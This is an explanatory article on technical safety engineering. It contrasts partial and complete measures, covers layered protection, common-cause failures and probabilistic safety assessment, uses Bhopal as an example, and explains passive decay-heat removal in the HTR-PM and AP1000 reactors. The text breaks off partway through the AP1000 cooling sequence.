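# Partial and complete technical safety measures: layered protection, passive safety, cost and complexity

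## When is a safety measure partial, and when is it complete?

A safety measure is a device, design choice or procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. A partial measure makes an accident less likely or less damaging but leaves some of the risk. A smoke alarm, for example, is a partial measure against death by fire. A complete measure rules out one specific accident. A house without a gas supply cannot have a leak from its own gas pipes, however careless its owner.

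Nuclear reactors provide examples of both kinds of measure. In most of the reactors now running, neutron-absorbing rods move into the core to stop the reaction, and pumps then push water through the core to carry off the remaining heat. This works only if the rods move and the pumps have power. The HTR-PM, a helium-cooled reactor at Shidaowan in the Chinese province of Shandong, depends far less on either. As its core heats up, the nuclear reaction slows by itself, and the core produces so little power for its size that the remaining heat can escape with no pump running. GRS, a German expert organisation for reactor safety, described in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* how Chinese engineers cut off the power supply to one of the plant's two reactor modules, which then cooled down without active intervention. The shutdown rods did go in during that test, so it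 tested the module's ability to cool itself more than its ability to stop the reaction by itself. The broader claim for the design is that the fuel should never exceed its design temperature, even if no shutdown or cooling system works.

### What has to go right in a reactor

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other nuclei. The ratio k is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power is steady when k = 1, grows when k is above 1, and dies away when k is below 1. Reactivity, defined as 1 − 1/k, measures how far the reaction is from the steady state and is positive when the reaction is growing.

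Fresh fuel has excess reactivity because it has to last for months or years. Control rods offset this excess by absorbing neutrons. In the small reactor module of the American company NuScale, for example, each control rod assembly has 24 rods containing boron carbide and an alloy of silver, indium and cadmium, according to *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025). A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, usually by inserting all the control rods into the core at once.

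A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, are radioactive and give off decay heat that control rods cannot stop. This heat amounts to several per cent of full power in the first moments, then declines over hours and days. If nothing removes it, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding fails, and in the worst case the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage and express its likelihood as a core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year.

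The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, lists three safety functions in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022): control the reaction, remove the heat, and confine the radioactive material. Each function has its own measures, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A reactor can scram (shut down rapidly) and still melt if it isn't cooled. The shutdown can also fail, as in an "anticipated transient without scram", when the fast shutdown system does not work during a type of disturbance that operators expect during the plant's life.

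### Hazard, accident and risk

The IAEA uses "hazard" to mean a potential for harm, or a condition that might work against safety. Decay heat is a hazard every day a plant runs, even when nothing goes wrong. An accident is an unintended event, such as an operating error or equipment failure, whose actual or potential consequences are too large to neglect, so an event can be an accident even if it injures nobody.

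Risk combines how often an accident happens with how bad it is. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, writes the usual product as r = w × c, where w is the frequency of the accident and c the severity of its consequences. With several possible accidents, the total is the sum of these products:

R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Suppose one accident would kill ten people and happens once in a thousand years, while another would kill a thousand and happens once in a hundred thousand years. Each adds an average of 0.01 deaths a year to the total. Many people would not consider them equally bad, so the IAEA cautions that adding up risks with very different consequences is controversial and that the resulting "expectation value" can mislead.

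A preventive measure lowers w, the frequency of the event, and a mitigating measure lowers c, its consequences. In Jahanian's example of a fire in a road tunnel, sprinklers, smoke extraction and evacuation don't make fires rarer, but they affect how many people a fire kills. A preventive measure either stops the event or doesn't, whereas mitigation can partly succeed, so defining its failure requires a threshold. For a ventilation damper with many independent louvres, an engineer might require at least 60% of them to open. The damper's probability of failure on demand (the chance that a measure does not work when needed) is then the probability that more than 40% of the louvres stay shut.

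Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are applied. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through the example of an aircraft that may stray from its path while taxiing. Four preventive barriers, including runtime monitoring and a switch to a backup controller, together with emergency braking as a last resort, reduce the risk from "medium" to "low". The risk does not reach zero, and the engineers aim to keep it within a stated limit, such as one excursion off the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Engineering uses "safe" in this limited sense. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Sakharov (2026) uses the word to mean that risk is under control according to the applicable requirements, and explicitly not that hazards are absent.

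### Inherent, passive, active

Reactor designers of the 1980s used stronger language. They advertised "inherent" and "passive" safety, often without a definition and sometimes with contradictory ones. Specialists met in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to sort the terms out, and their work led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The drafters imposed what they called a "sanity test" on themselves. No definition could be so loose that someone might have called the plants at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before their accidents. (The first suffered a partial core melt in Pennsylvania in 1979. The second exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.)

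Under the 1991 definition, a plant has an inherent safety characteristic when its designers have eliminated a specified hazard through their choice of materials and design concept. For example, the IAEA considers a plant that contains no combustible material inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens during an accident. The definition draws on the work of Trevor Kletz, a British writer on chemical industry safety, who never explicitly defined the term himself.

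Where a hazard remains, designers must add engineered systems to control it, and these may be active or passive. An active system, such as a pump powered by the electricity grid, needs outside power, signals or forces to work. A passive system relies on natural laws, the properties of its materials and energy stored inside it, as when hot water rises, cools and sinks again without a pump. It can still have a small active start, such as a valve that opens once to let the water circulate. The IAEA sorts passive systems into four categories by how self-contained they are, and the least self-contained category can include control rods that fall under gravity after an electronic trip. Rods are therefore not inherently active, and it would be a mistake to equate "partial" with "rods" and "complete" with "passive".

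The drafters considered a simpler criterion, "no moving parts", but dropped it because it would have required a list of exceptions. Everyone agreed that a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, should count as passive although it moves. Some objected to including check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, mainly because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to define passive devices by how they operate and to treat reliability separately, since workmanship affects the reliability of both passive and active devices.

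A part is *fail-safe* with respect to a stated failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. Control rods that hang from electromagnets are fail-safe against a loss of power, because the magnets release them and they drop, but not against a bent channel that jams them halfway. A cooling pump whose breakdown starts a second pump is not fail-safe, because safety then depends on the second pump, which may also break down.

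The *grace period* is how long a safety function holds after an accident begins without anyone having to act. A figure for it is of little use unless the analyst specifies which accidents it covers and what radiation dose outside the plant is acceptable during that time. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives typical values of 20 minutes to 12 hours. Passive systems can provide a grace period, but so can automatic pumps or the heat capacity of a concrete building. The 1991 drafters preferred the term to "walkaway safe", which might suggest that the staff are free to leave.

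The sharpest distinction in these definitions is between inherent characteristics and everything else. The IAEA describes an inherent characteristic as "not subject to failure of any kind" and equates it with absolute safety from the hazard in question. If there is no fuel for a fire, for example, there is no failure probability to estimate. Engineered systems such as valves, pools and cooling ducts can always fail, however good they are, so their failure probability must be estimated even if it is very small. Passive systems avoid some causes of failure, such as a blackout or an operator who does nothing, but they are not necessarily reliable, because a pipe can still break, a structure can still give way, and a saboteur can still interfere.

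### Complete against which accident?

The same IAEA document advises against calling a whole nuclear power plant, or its reactor, "inherently safe" without qualification, advice that designers and journalists have often ignored. The description would be accurate only if the plant had no inherent hazards. The IAEA lists the fission products and their decay heat, the excess reactivity that could cause a surge in power, and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and vigorous chemical reactions could release. Removing all of these hazards appeared impossible in a power reactor of any practical size. The fission products alone seem to rule it out, since every fission reactor produces them.

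In *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the IAEA repeated the advice and extended it to the term "catastrophe free". It objected that the term implies absolute safety, "which is unrealistic", and suggests that other designs are far from absolutely safe.

The HTR-PM is a good test of the advice because the safety claim made for it is unusually strong. Its fuel consists of spheres the size of a billiard ball, each containing thousands of coated particles that tolerate great heat. GRS accepts that a core melt should be physically impossible in this design, but it calls the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics rather than an inherently safe reactor. The three safety functions still apply, and other accidents remain possible. Air that enters through leaks can oxidise the graphite in the core, although significant early entry takes two leaks at once, which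 GRS considers relatively unlikely. Water is a more difficult problem because the steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the helium circuit. A broken tube could push water or steam into the core, where it would raise reactivity, attack the graphite and open the safety valves. Alongside the complete measure against core melt, the designers therefore included partial measures against water entry. They placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and provided ways to isolate it and relieve its pressure.

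Calling a safety measure "complete" is meaningful only if the claim names the failure it prevents and the conditions under which it works. An engineer can check whether a measure is complete against melting of the core, but "complete" on its own has the same problem as an unqualified "inherently safe". NuScale's module sits in a pool that takes up heat by warming and then boiling if the plant loses power. This keeps a power failure from overheating the core, which is the critical danger in a plant with electric pumps. But the protection depends on the pool being there and holding water, and the module still has control rods for the chain reaction.

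The IAEA speaks of eliminating a *hazard*, whereas GRS grants inherently safe characteristics to a reactor whose design rules out an *accident scenario*. The HTR-PM still has the hazard of decay heat, as every reactor does, but its designers prevented that heat from melting the fuel through their choice of fuel, a low power density and passive cooling. A complete measure, in GRS's sense, rules out a named accident. If it relies on an engineered passive system, the claim that it is complete is only as strong as the evidence that nothing credible can stop that system from working. An inherent characteristic in the strict 1991 sense does not depend on such evidence.

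### Coverage and effectiveness

Ruling out an accident altogether sounds better than merely making accidents less likely, and it may not be. It depends on how much of the total risk the named accident carries. Take the sum R from above and let a measure act on some of the accidents in it. Its coverage is the share of R that those accidents make up. Its effectiveness is the fraction of their risk that it takes away. Then

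share of risk removed = coverage × effectiveness

A hypothetical plant has 100 units of risk. Measure A fully prevents a group of accidents that account for 40 of those units. Measure B removes 70% of the risk of every accident.

| | Coverage | Effectiveness | Risk removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A (complete) | 40% | 100% | 40 units | 60 units |
| Measure B (partial) | 100% | 70% | 70 units | 30 units |

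The complete measure leaves twice as much risk as the partial one. The two would leave equal risk only if the accidents the complete measure rules out made up 70% of the total risk. Coverage here means a share of risk, not a count of accident types, so a measure that prevents nine kinds of accident out of ten does little if the tenth carries most of the risk. If a measure works better against some accidents than others, its effectiveness is an average weighted by the risk of each accident.

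A safety measure's effectiveness depends on how much loss it prevents when it works and how reliably it works. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a framework for automated driving, defines the minimum achievable risk as what would remain if the safety functions never failed. The actual residual risk is higher because their integrity is below 100%. For example, if a sprinkler system prevents 80% of the loss when it works, and fails to work one time in ten, its effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Both factors equal 1 for an inherent characteristic. A passive system may also prevent all of the loss when it works, but by the IAEA's reasoning its reliability cannot be exactly 1.

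Engineers who design fire and gas detection systems make a similar distinction. A technical report from the standards body ISA, cited by Jahanian, uses one number for how well the sensors cover the hazard and another for how well the final equipment acts on it, and combines both with the probability of failure on demand. Coverage in that report refers to sensors rather than a share of the plant's total risk, but the reason for multiplying is the same, since even a perfect extinguisher doesn't help if no detector picks up the fire.

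The weak spot in the comparison of A and B is the sum it starts from. If A's 40 units come from one rare accident that would empty a city, and the other 60 from mishaps that injure one or two workers at a time, a reasonable person could prefer A despite its larger residual figure. The formula cannot resolve this choice because it adds up unlike consequences, a practice the IAEA cautions about.

The shares depend on an analyst's list of accidents and estimate of how bad each one can get. In September 2008, an electrical fault during powering tests at the LHC developed into an arc and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flow, as Sakharov recounts, substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, and the laboratory had to reassess the scenario and modify its protection.

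## How much risk do several partial measures remove together?

Few plants rely on a single safety measure. A fuel depot may fit one tank with a level gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic shut-off valve, so that petrol spills only if all three fail. Each measure is called a layer, and using several successive layers against one hazard is called defence in depth. If the layers fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so a few mediocre measures can together make an accident very rare. The true risk may be ten or more times higher than this calculation suggests if one cause can defeat several layers at once.

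### Five levels of defence

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, is the standard account of defence in depth for nuclear plants. It divides a plant's protection into five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures | Choice of site, design margins, sound materials, trained staff |
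| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic limits on power and pressure, periodic inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems that respond to a broken coolant pipe |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Filtered venting of the containment, any available source of fresh water |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

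The first four levels protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. In a water-cooled reactor, these barriers are the solid fuel, its metal cladding, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment. The group considers barriers alone insufficient because they need protection too.

Prevention comes first because a plant usually performs less well and less predictably once it has left its normal state. Even so, the group would not let an operator drop the evacuation plans just because the earlier levels look strong. Having several working elements of defence also does not justify running a plant while another is missing.

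The levels help only if a failure at one does not spread to the next. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment needed to control it, so designers divide the plant into fire zones and keep duplicate equipment apart. For a few failures, designers cannot provide independent levels. The IAEA group's example is the sudden failure of the pressure vessel, the steel container around the core. Protection then consists of several precautions against the failure itself, such as careful choice of materials, extra safety margins and periodic inspection.

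### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the study of human error. Reason (2000), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, contrasted blaming individuals for forgetfulness or inattention (the "person approach") with examining their working conditions and building defences against their errors (the "system approach"). He pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes these holes as opening and closing at random. Harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up.

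Reason also distinguished active from latent failures, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* recounts. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers, such as opening the wrong valve. Latent failures come from management decisions or flawed design and may remain unnoticed until something else goes wrong.

If the holes open independently, the chance that they line up is the product of the chances for each slice. But a latent failure, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, can open holes in several slices at once, and the product then understates the risk.

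### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) turns the stack of slices into arithmetic. Chemical and fuel companies use it to decide whether a site needs another layer. The analyst takes one accident scenario, such as an overflowing tank, and estimates how often each initiating event (the fault or mistake that starts the sequence) occurs in a year. The next step is to list the independent layers that could stop the sequence and give each a probability of failure on demand. The accident frequency f is then the frequency of the initiating event, f₀, multiplied by the failure probabilities of the layers:

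f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Many analysts also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that leaking vapour ignites or that someone is standing nearby. They then compare the result with a target frequency. If it is too high, they can use the gap to work out how reliable an additional layer would have to be.

Suppose a dangerous demand arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. One layer, an operator who responds to an alarm, fails 1 time in 10. Behind the operator are two identical shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow, and each fails 1 time in 100. If all the failures are independent, the accident frequency is

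0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

or one accident in a million years. This exactly meets a target of 0.000001 a year.

No single layer in the example is especially reliable. The IAEA group counts this as a practical advantage of independent levels, because moderate failure rates can be observed. An engineer can check a claim of 1 failure in 100 by testing a valve several hundred times, but cannot observe a tank for a million years. The final figure also depends heavily on the valves failing independently, which testing them one at a time does not show.

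Analysts do not always treat the assumption with care. In 2005, an overfilled petrol tank caused an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and operators of similar sites afterwards sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven of these studies in detail. Most used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data, and some handled the links between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently.

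Some studies also broke an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. For example, an analyst might give an operator a 1-in-100 chance of misreading a gauge and a 1-in-100 chance of skipping a later check, then multiply them to get a 1-in-10,000 chance of both, even though a tired operator could easily make both errors on the same night.

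One of the seven studies concerned kerosene and ethanol deliveries by ship. Site staff watched the tank gauges and stopped the transfer by hand if a level rose too high. A separately wired alarm sounded in the control room and at the jetty, but both protections relied on people to notice the problem, communicate and shut down the transfer manually. The study's target was 10⁻⁶, but it was unclear what risk that number measured or who faced it.

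Chambers and colleagues worked only from the documents that companies had submitted, so they may have misjudged individual sites. They found that only one study tested how changing an input affected its result, and it varied a single input. Most of the consultants behind the studies had still recommended high-integrity overfill protection. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position, given the weaknesses in the calculations.

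### When layers fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several layers or copies fail. The IAEA's *Proposal for a Technology-Neutral Safety Approach for New Reactor Designs* (2007) lists design and manufacturing faults, maintenance errors, natural events and knock-on effects from elsewhere in the plant. The two valves in the example may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may set both wrongly.

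The beta-factor model adds one number to the calculation to allow for this. β is the fraction of a device's failures that strike all the identical copies together. If each valve fails with probability p = 0.01 and β is 10%, the shared cause accounts for 0.001 of that probability and separate failures for the remaining 0.009. The pair fails if both valves fail separately or if the shared cause strikes, so its failure probability is approximately

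((1 − β)p)² + βp = 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081

Independence would have given 0.01², or 0.0001. The accident frequency therefore rises from 0.000001 to about 0.000011 a year, roughly elevenfold, although each valve on its own is exactly as reliable as before. The shared cause now accounts for more than nine-tenths of the pair's failures. The answer changes considerably with β:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Pair fails, per demand | Average time between accidents |
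|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00010 | 1,000,000 years |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 505,000 years |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 169,000 years |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 93,000 years |
| 20% | 0.00206 | 48,000 years |

A third identical valve hardly helps. With β at 10%, the probability that all three fail is 0.009³ + 0.001, or about 0.001001, only 7% lower than with two. If the failures were independent, the third valve would make failure of the whole group 100 times less likely. However many identical valves the company buys, the group will still fail at least 1 time in 1,000, because the shared cause disables all of them that often.

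A layer of a different kind reduces the risk much more than a third valve does. If the company adds a device that fails 1 time in 10 but shares no causes of failure with the valves, the accident frequency falls tenfold, to just above the original target. Even a device that failed nine times in ten would reduce the risk by 10%, slightly more than the third valve does. An unrelated device could also replace the second valve. Pairing the first valve with one that fails 1 time in 10 gives a joint failure probability of 0.001, slightly lower than that of two identical valves that each fail 1 time in 100.

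These figures depend on β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. The model is also crude because it treats a shared cause as disabling every copy, although it might disable only two of three. Using different designs does not guarantee independence either. The IAEA's 2007 document advises designers to look for similar materials, similar manufacturing processes and common support systems in equipment that appears diverse. Two pumps of different makes will both stop if they share a power supply and it fails. Diversity also complicates operation, testing and maintenance, and it may introduce equipment less reliable than what the plant already has.

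Failures that share a cause need different remedies depending on the cause. Distance and walls protect duplicate equipment from a fire or flood, but not from a design error that every copy contains. Using different designs helps with the design error, but two different pumps will both stop if the room they share floods. Separation is hardest where a plant's cables and controls converge, as in control rooms and cable rooms.

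The problem persists in newer designs. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the advisory group found the five levels still valid for small modular reactors but wanted adequate independence between them. It warned that these reactors might be more prone to common-cause failures, because several modules on one site can share a control room or a reactor pool. Safety limits based on the release from one damaged module would be inadequate if a single event damaged several.

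A protective layer can also fail from the same cause that starts the accident. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes an accident with a unit that captures the petrol vapour displaced when tankers are loaded. The unit's overfill protection was not independent of the ordinary control system, so when the control system failed, the protection failed too and petrol escaped.

Suppose half of the demands in the worked example came from a controller fault of this type, and the alarm ran on the same controller. The alarm, which is the first layer, would then fail in all those cases. With β still at 10%, the accident frequency would be about 0.00006 a year, roughly sixty times what it would be if the layers were fully independent. Sakharov describes the opposite arrangement at ATLAS, one of the LHC's large detectors, where a dedicated safety system can put equipment into a safe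 state independently of the routine controls.

### Bhopal

Several layers of protection failed in the worst industrial accident on record. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. The contents boiled, and the gas spread over the city while people slept, killing thousands. How the water got in is still disputed, but it is well established that the plant's protections were in poor condition.

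A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction, but the plant's staff had shut it down months earlier. A flare tower should have burned escaping gas, but workers had disconnected it for a pipe repair. The scrubber, which neutralised gas with caustic soda, was far too small for the release, and the water sprays did not reach the top of the stack, where the gas escaped.

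An analyst who gave each of these four protections a 1-in-10 chance of failing, and treated them as independent, would have put the chance of losing all four at 1 in 10,000. On that night, losing all four was close to certain. The refrigeration unit and the flare were out of service because the plant's management tolerated their absence while the tank was still full. The scrubber and the sprays shared a different weakness, since neither could handle such a large release. Better maintenance would not have fixed this, and the beta-factor model does not represent it well, because equipment can work as designed and still be too small. INSAG-10, written twelve years later for nuclear plants, addresses the problem of missing equipment with its rule against operating without an element of defence. Fixing the lack of capacity would have required a realistic estimate of the largest possible release.

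### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) extends this arithmetic to a whole nuclear plant. Event trees follow an initiating event through the success or failure of each protection in turn, and fault trees trace a protection's failure back to component failures and operator errors. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage.

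Light-water reactors, the most common type, usually have a calculated core damage frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018). For some new or heavily upgraded plants, the figure is near 1 in a million. The calculated frequency of a large early release of radioactivity is typically a tenth of the core damage frequency.

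The same paper compares these numbers with the historical record. The world's reactors had run for some 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to and including the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The paper counts three core damage accidents in that time (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors counts separately. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 1 to 1.5 accidents would be expected.

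The excess is weaker evidence than it looks. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing three or more over such a period is between 8% and 19%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls below 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the high end of the calculated range, but hardly with the low end as an average for all the reactors that have ever run. Chernobyl also complicates the comparison because it was not a light-water reactor. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

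To get more data, they used 99 nuclear events that had each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least S is proportional to 1/S^0.7. A loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer, so the largest accidents account for a disproportionate share of the total damage. They found that PSA curves underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. However, those curves came from risk studies of the 1950s and 1970s and described power reactors, while the events came from several kinds of nuclear facility.

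They suggested cascades as the explanation. In their model, each broken barrier multiplies the damage and creates a fixed chance that another will break. If that chance is 50% and each step multiplies the damage by 2.7, the losses roughly follow the power law they observed. They found that the rate of events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, while the proportion of small to large losses stayed the same. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but not at stopping them from getting worse. In terms of the five levels, this means progress mainly at the first levels.

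Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assembled a set of 174 events and also found that accidents had become less frequent. Unlike the analysis of 99 events, theirs showed a change in the sizes of the losses. Among events that cost at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became relatively more common. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. Wheatley and his colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in the median may reflect fuller reporting of small accidents after Three Mile Island.

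According to Wheatley and colleagues, PSA specialists reply that their critics overlook the limited scope of most assessments. Many cover only normal operation, or only events that begin inside the plant, so they don't estimate the total risk. Yet the IAEA group reported in 1996 that some assessments had found that shutdown periods contributed about as much to core damage frequency as operation at power. Specialists also object to pooling accidents over time, because operators change their plants after each accident, so the next one happens under different conditions. The critics answer that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns in their losses.

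The specialists defend the method fairly, but they concede that a core damage frequency with a limited scope is not the same as the risk to the public. Sornette and colleagues add that most assessments consider one reactor at a time and assume a good safety culture, so they can leave out an earthquake that strikes several reactors or managers who neglect every layer of protection. PSA is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same plant or finding its weakest protection, because many of the omissions affect both sides of the comparison.

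Operating experience cannot confirm very low estimates of core damage frequency. To show with 95% confidence that core damage is rarer than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the industry would need about 300,000 reactor-years without any, or about 750 years with 400 reactors. The IAEA group accepted in 1996 that values much smaller than this would be difficult to validate. It therefore asked designers of future plants to improve the containment of radioactive material as well as to make core damage less likely.

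## How does a passively safe reactor work, compared with control rods and pumps?

In a conventional reactor, the control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds of a fault and need no power to do so. The pumps that remove the decay heat must run for days, and they fail if they lose electricity. Passively safe designs therefore change the cooling first, replacing pumps with gravity, evaporation and heat conduction through solid material. Some can also slow the chain reaction without the rods.

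### The conventional arrangement

Sensors in and around the core measure neutron flux, which indicates power, and the coolant's temperature, pressure and flow. Each quantity usually has several measuring channels, and trip logic triggers a scram when enough of them, commonly two out of four, read beyond a limit. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, describe a temperature trip of this kind at EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho.

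The two-out-of-four rule limits both missed faults and false alarms. Suppose each channel has a chance q = 0.01 of missing a real fault. The trip fails only if at least three channels miss it, which has a probability of

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ ≈ 0.000004

Suppose each channel also has a 1-in-100 chance of a false alarm in a given month. If any single channel could stop the reactor, a needless scram would occur in about 4 months out of 100. Requiring two channels to agree cuts this to about 6 months out of 10,000. Both figures assume the channels fail independently.

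The logic starts a scram by cutting off a current. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, this releases the rods from their electromagnets, and they fall into the core. In a boiling-water reactor the rods enter from below, so stored pressure pushes them up. Within minutes of a scram, fission produces almost no heat. This half of the protection has few parts and tolerates some failures. Designers commonly assume that the most effective rod sticks outside the core, and they require the others to shut the reactor down without it.

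Cooling after the scram is more complicated. In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps send feedwater to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor's water. If a pipe breaks, motor-driven pumps inject fresh water into the core. The pumps run on grid power, and if the grid fails, diesel generators have to start, come up to speed and take on the load. The plant needs several pumps with separate power supplies, because any one of them may be broken or under repair.

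Even a conventional plant has one important source of cooling water that needs no power, the accumulator. The IAEA's *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* describes it as a tank about three-quarters full of cold water, with compressed nitrogen above the water. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. Pressure in the reactor normally holds the tank's check valves shut. When a large leak lowers that pressure, the nitrogen forces the valves open and drives the water into the core. But the tank empties within minutes, while the core keeps producing decay heat for far longer.

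### How much decay heat is there?

A rough answer comes from the Way–Wigner approximation, which carries the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with t and T in seconds. The second term matters because a reactor that has run only a short time has accumulated fewer long-lived fission products.

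Take a reactor that has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, and then stops. One hour later, t is 3,600, the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Their difference times 0.0622 is 0.010, or 1% of full power. The same calculation for other times gives these figures for a large reactor and a small module:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 3,400 MW reactor | 250 MW module |
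|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 205 MW | 15 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 87 MW | 6.4 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 34 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 15 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 11 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4.4 MW | 0.3 MW |

All power figures in the table are thermal. A power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 3,400 MW core produces about 1,100 MW of electricity.

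The approximation is somewhat low. For the AP1000 reactor, *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout*, from the American manufacturer Westinghouse, gives 1% after two hours (the formula gives 0.86%), 0.5% after 36 hours (0.39%) and slightly more than a third of 1% after 72 hours (0.32%).

The heat released over the first three days equals about 19 minutes of output at full power. In the large reactor, that is enough to boil away about 1,700 tonnes of water already at boiling point. To do without pumps, a designer has to store that much water above where it is needed or remove the heat another way.

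### Why small, thin cores can cool themselves

Heat can also leave through the solid material of the core, if there is little enough of it per cubic metre. Consider a long cylinder that produces heat evenly and conducts it outwards. Its centre is hotter than its edge by

ΔT = qR²/4λ

where q is now the heat produced per cubic metre, R is the radius and λ is the conductivity of the material. Halving the heat production halves the temperature difference. Halving the radius cuts it to a quarter.

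The pebble-bed reactor at Shidaowan, the HTR-PM, uses both effects. Its core produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that of a pressurised-water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. An hour after shutdown, the decay heat is therefore about 32 kW per cubic metre, compared with nearly 1 MW in the water-cooled core. The Chinese engineers also limited the core's diameter and each module's power.

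The drawback is that the core is large for its output. At 3.2 MW per cubic metre, a 250 MW module needs a core of about 78 cubic metres. A pressurised-water core with thirty times the power density would produce 3,400 MW from about 35 cubic metres. Matching that output with pebble-bed cores of the same narrow shape would take more than a dozen modules, so this kind of plant expands by adding reactors.

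A reactor that cools itself with water can be much larger, because evaporation removes a lot of heat. A day after shutdown, the large reactor's 15 MW would boil off about 7 kilograms of water a second. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes an American industry official who thought that gravity-fed cooling would work in plants well above 600 MW electric, though nobody yet knew the limit. The official mentioned 900 to 1,000 MW as feasible, and the AP1000 later exceeded that, at about 1,100 MW electric. Such plants would still have somewhat larger cores for their output, because their designers had lowered the power density.

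### The AP1000

The AP1000 is a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power of 3,415 MW, and the first four units entered commercial operation in 2018 and early 2019. It shuts down with ordinary control rods. Its novelty lies in what happens to the heat afterwards. If the plant loses the grid and its standby diesels fail to start, the sequence runs as follows in Westinghouse's timeline:

1. Within about a minute the control rods are in the core, and the chain reaction stops.
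2. At about two minutes, the falling water level in the steam generators triggers the passive core cooling. Valves open on the outlet of a heat exchanger, a bank of tubes submerged in a large water tank inside the containment.
3. Hot water from the reactor rises into the tubes, gives up heat to the tank, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor. The tubes sit higher than the reactor's pipes, so this circulation continues without a pump.
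4. At about five hours the tank begins to boil, and steam fills the containment.
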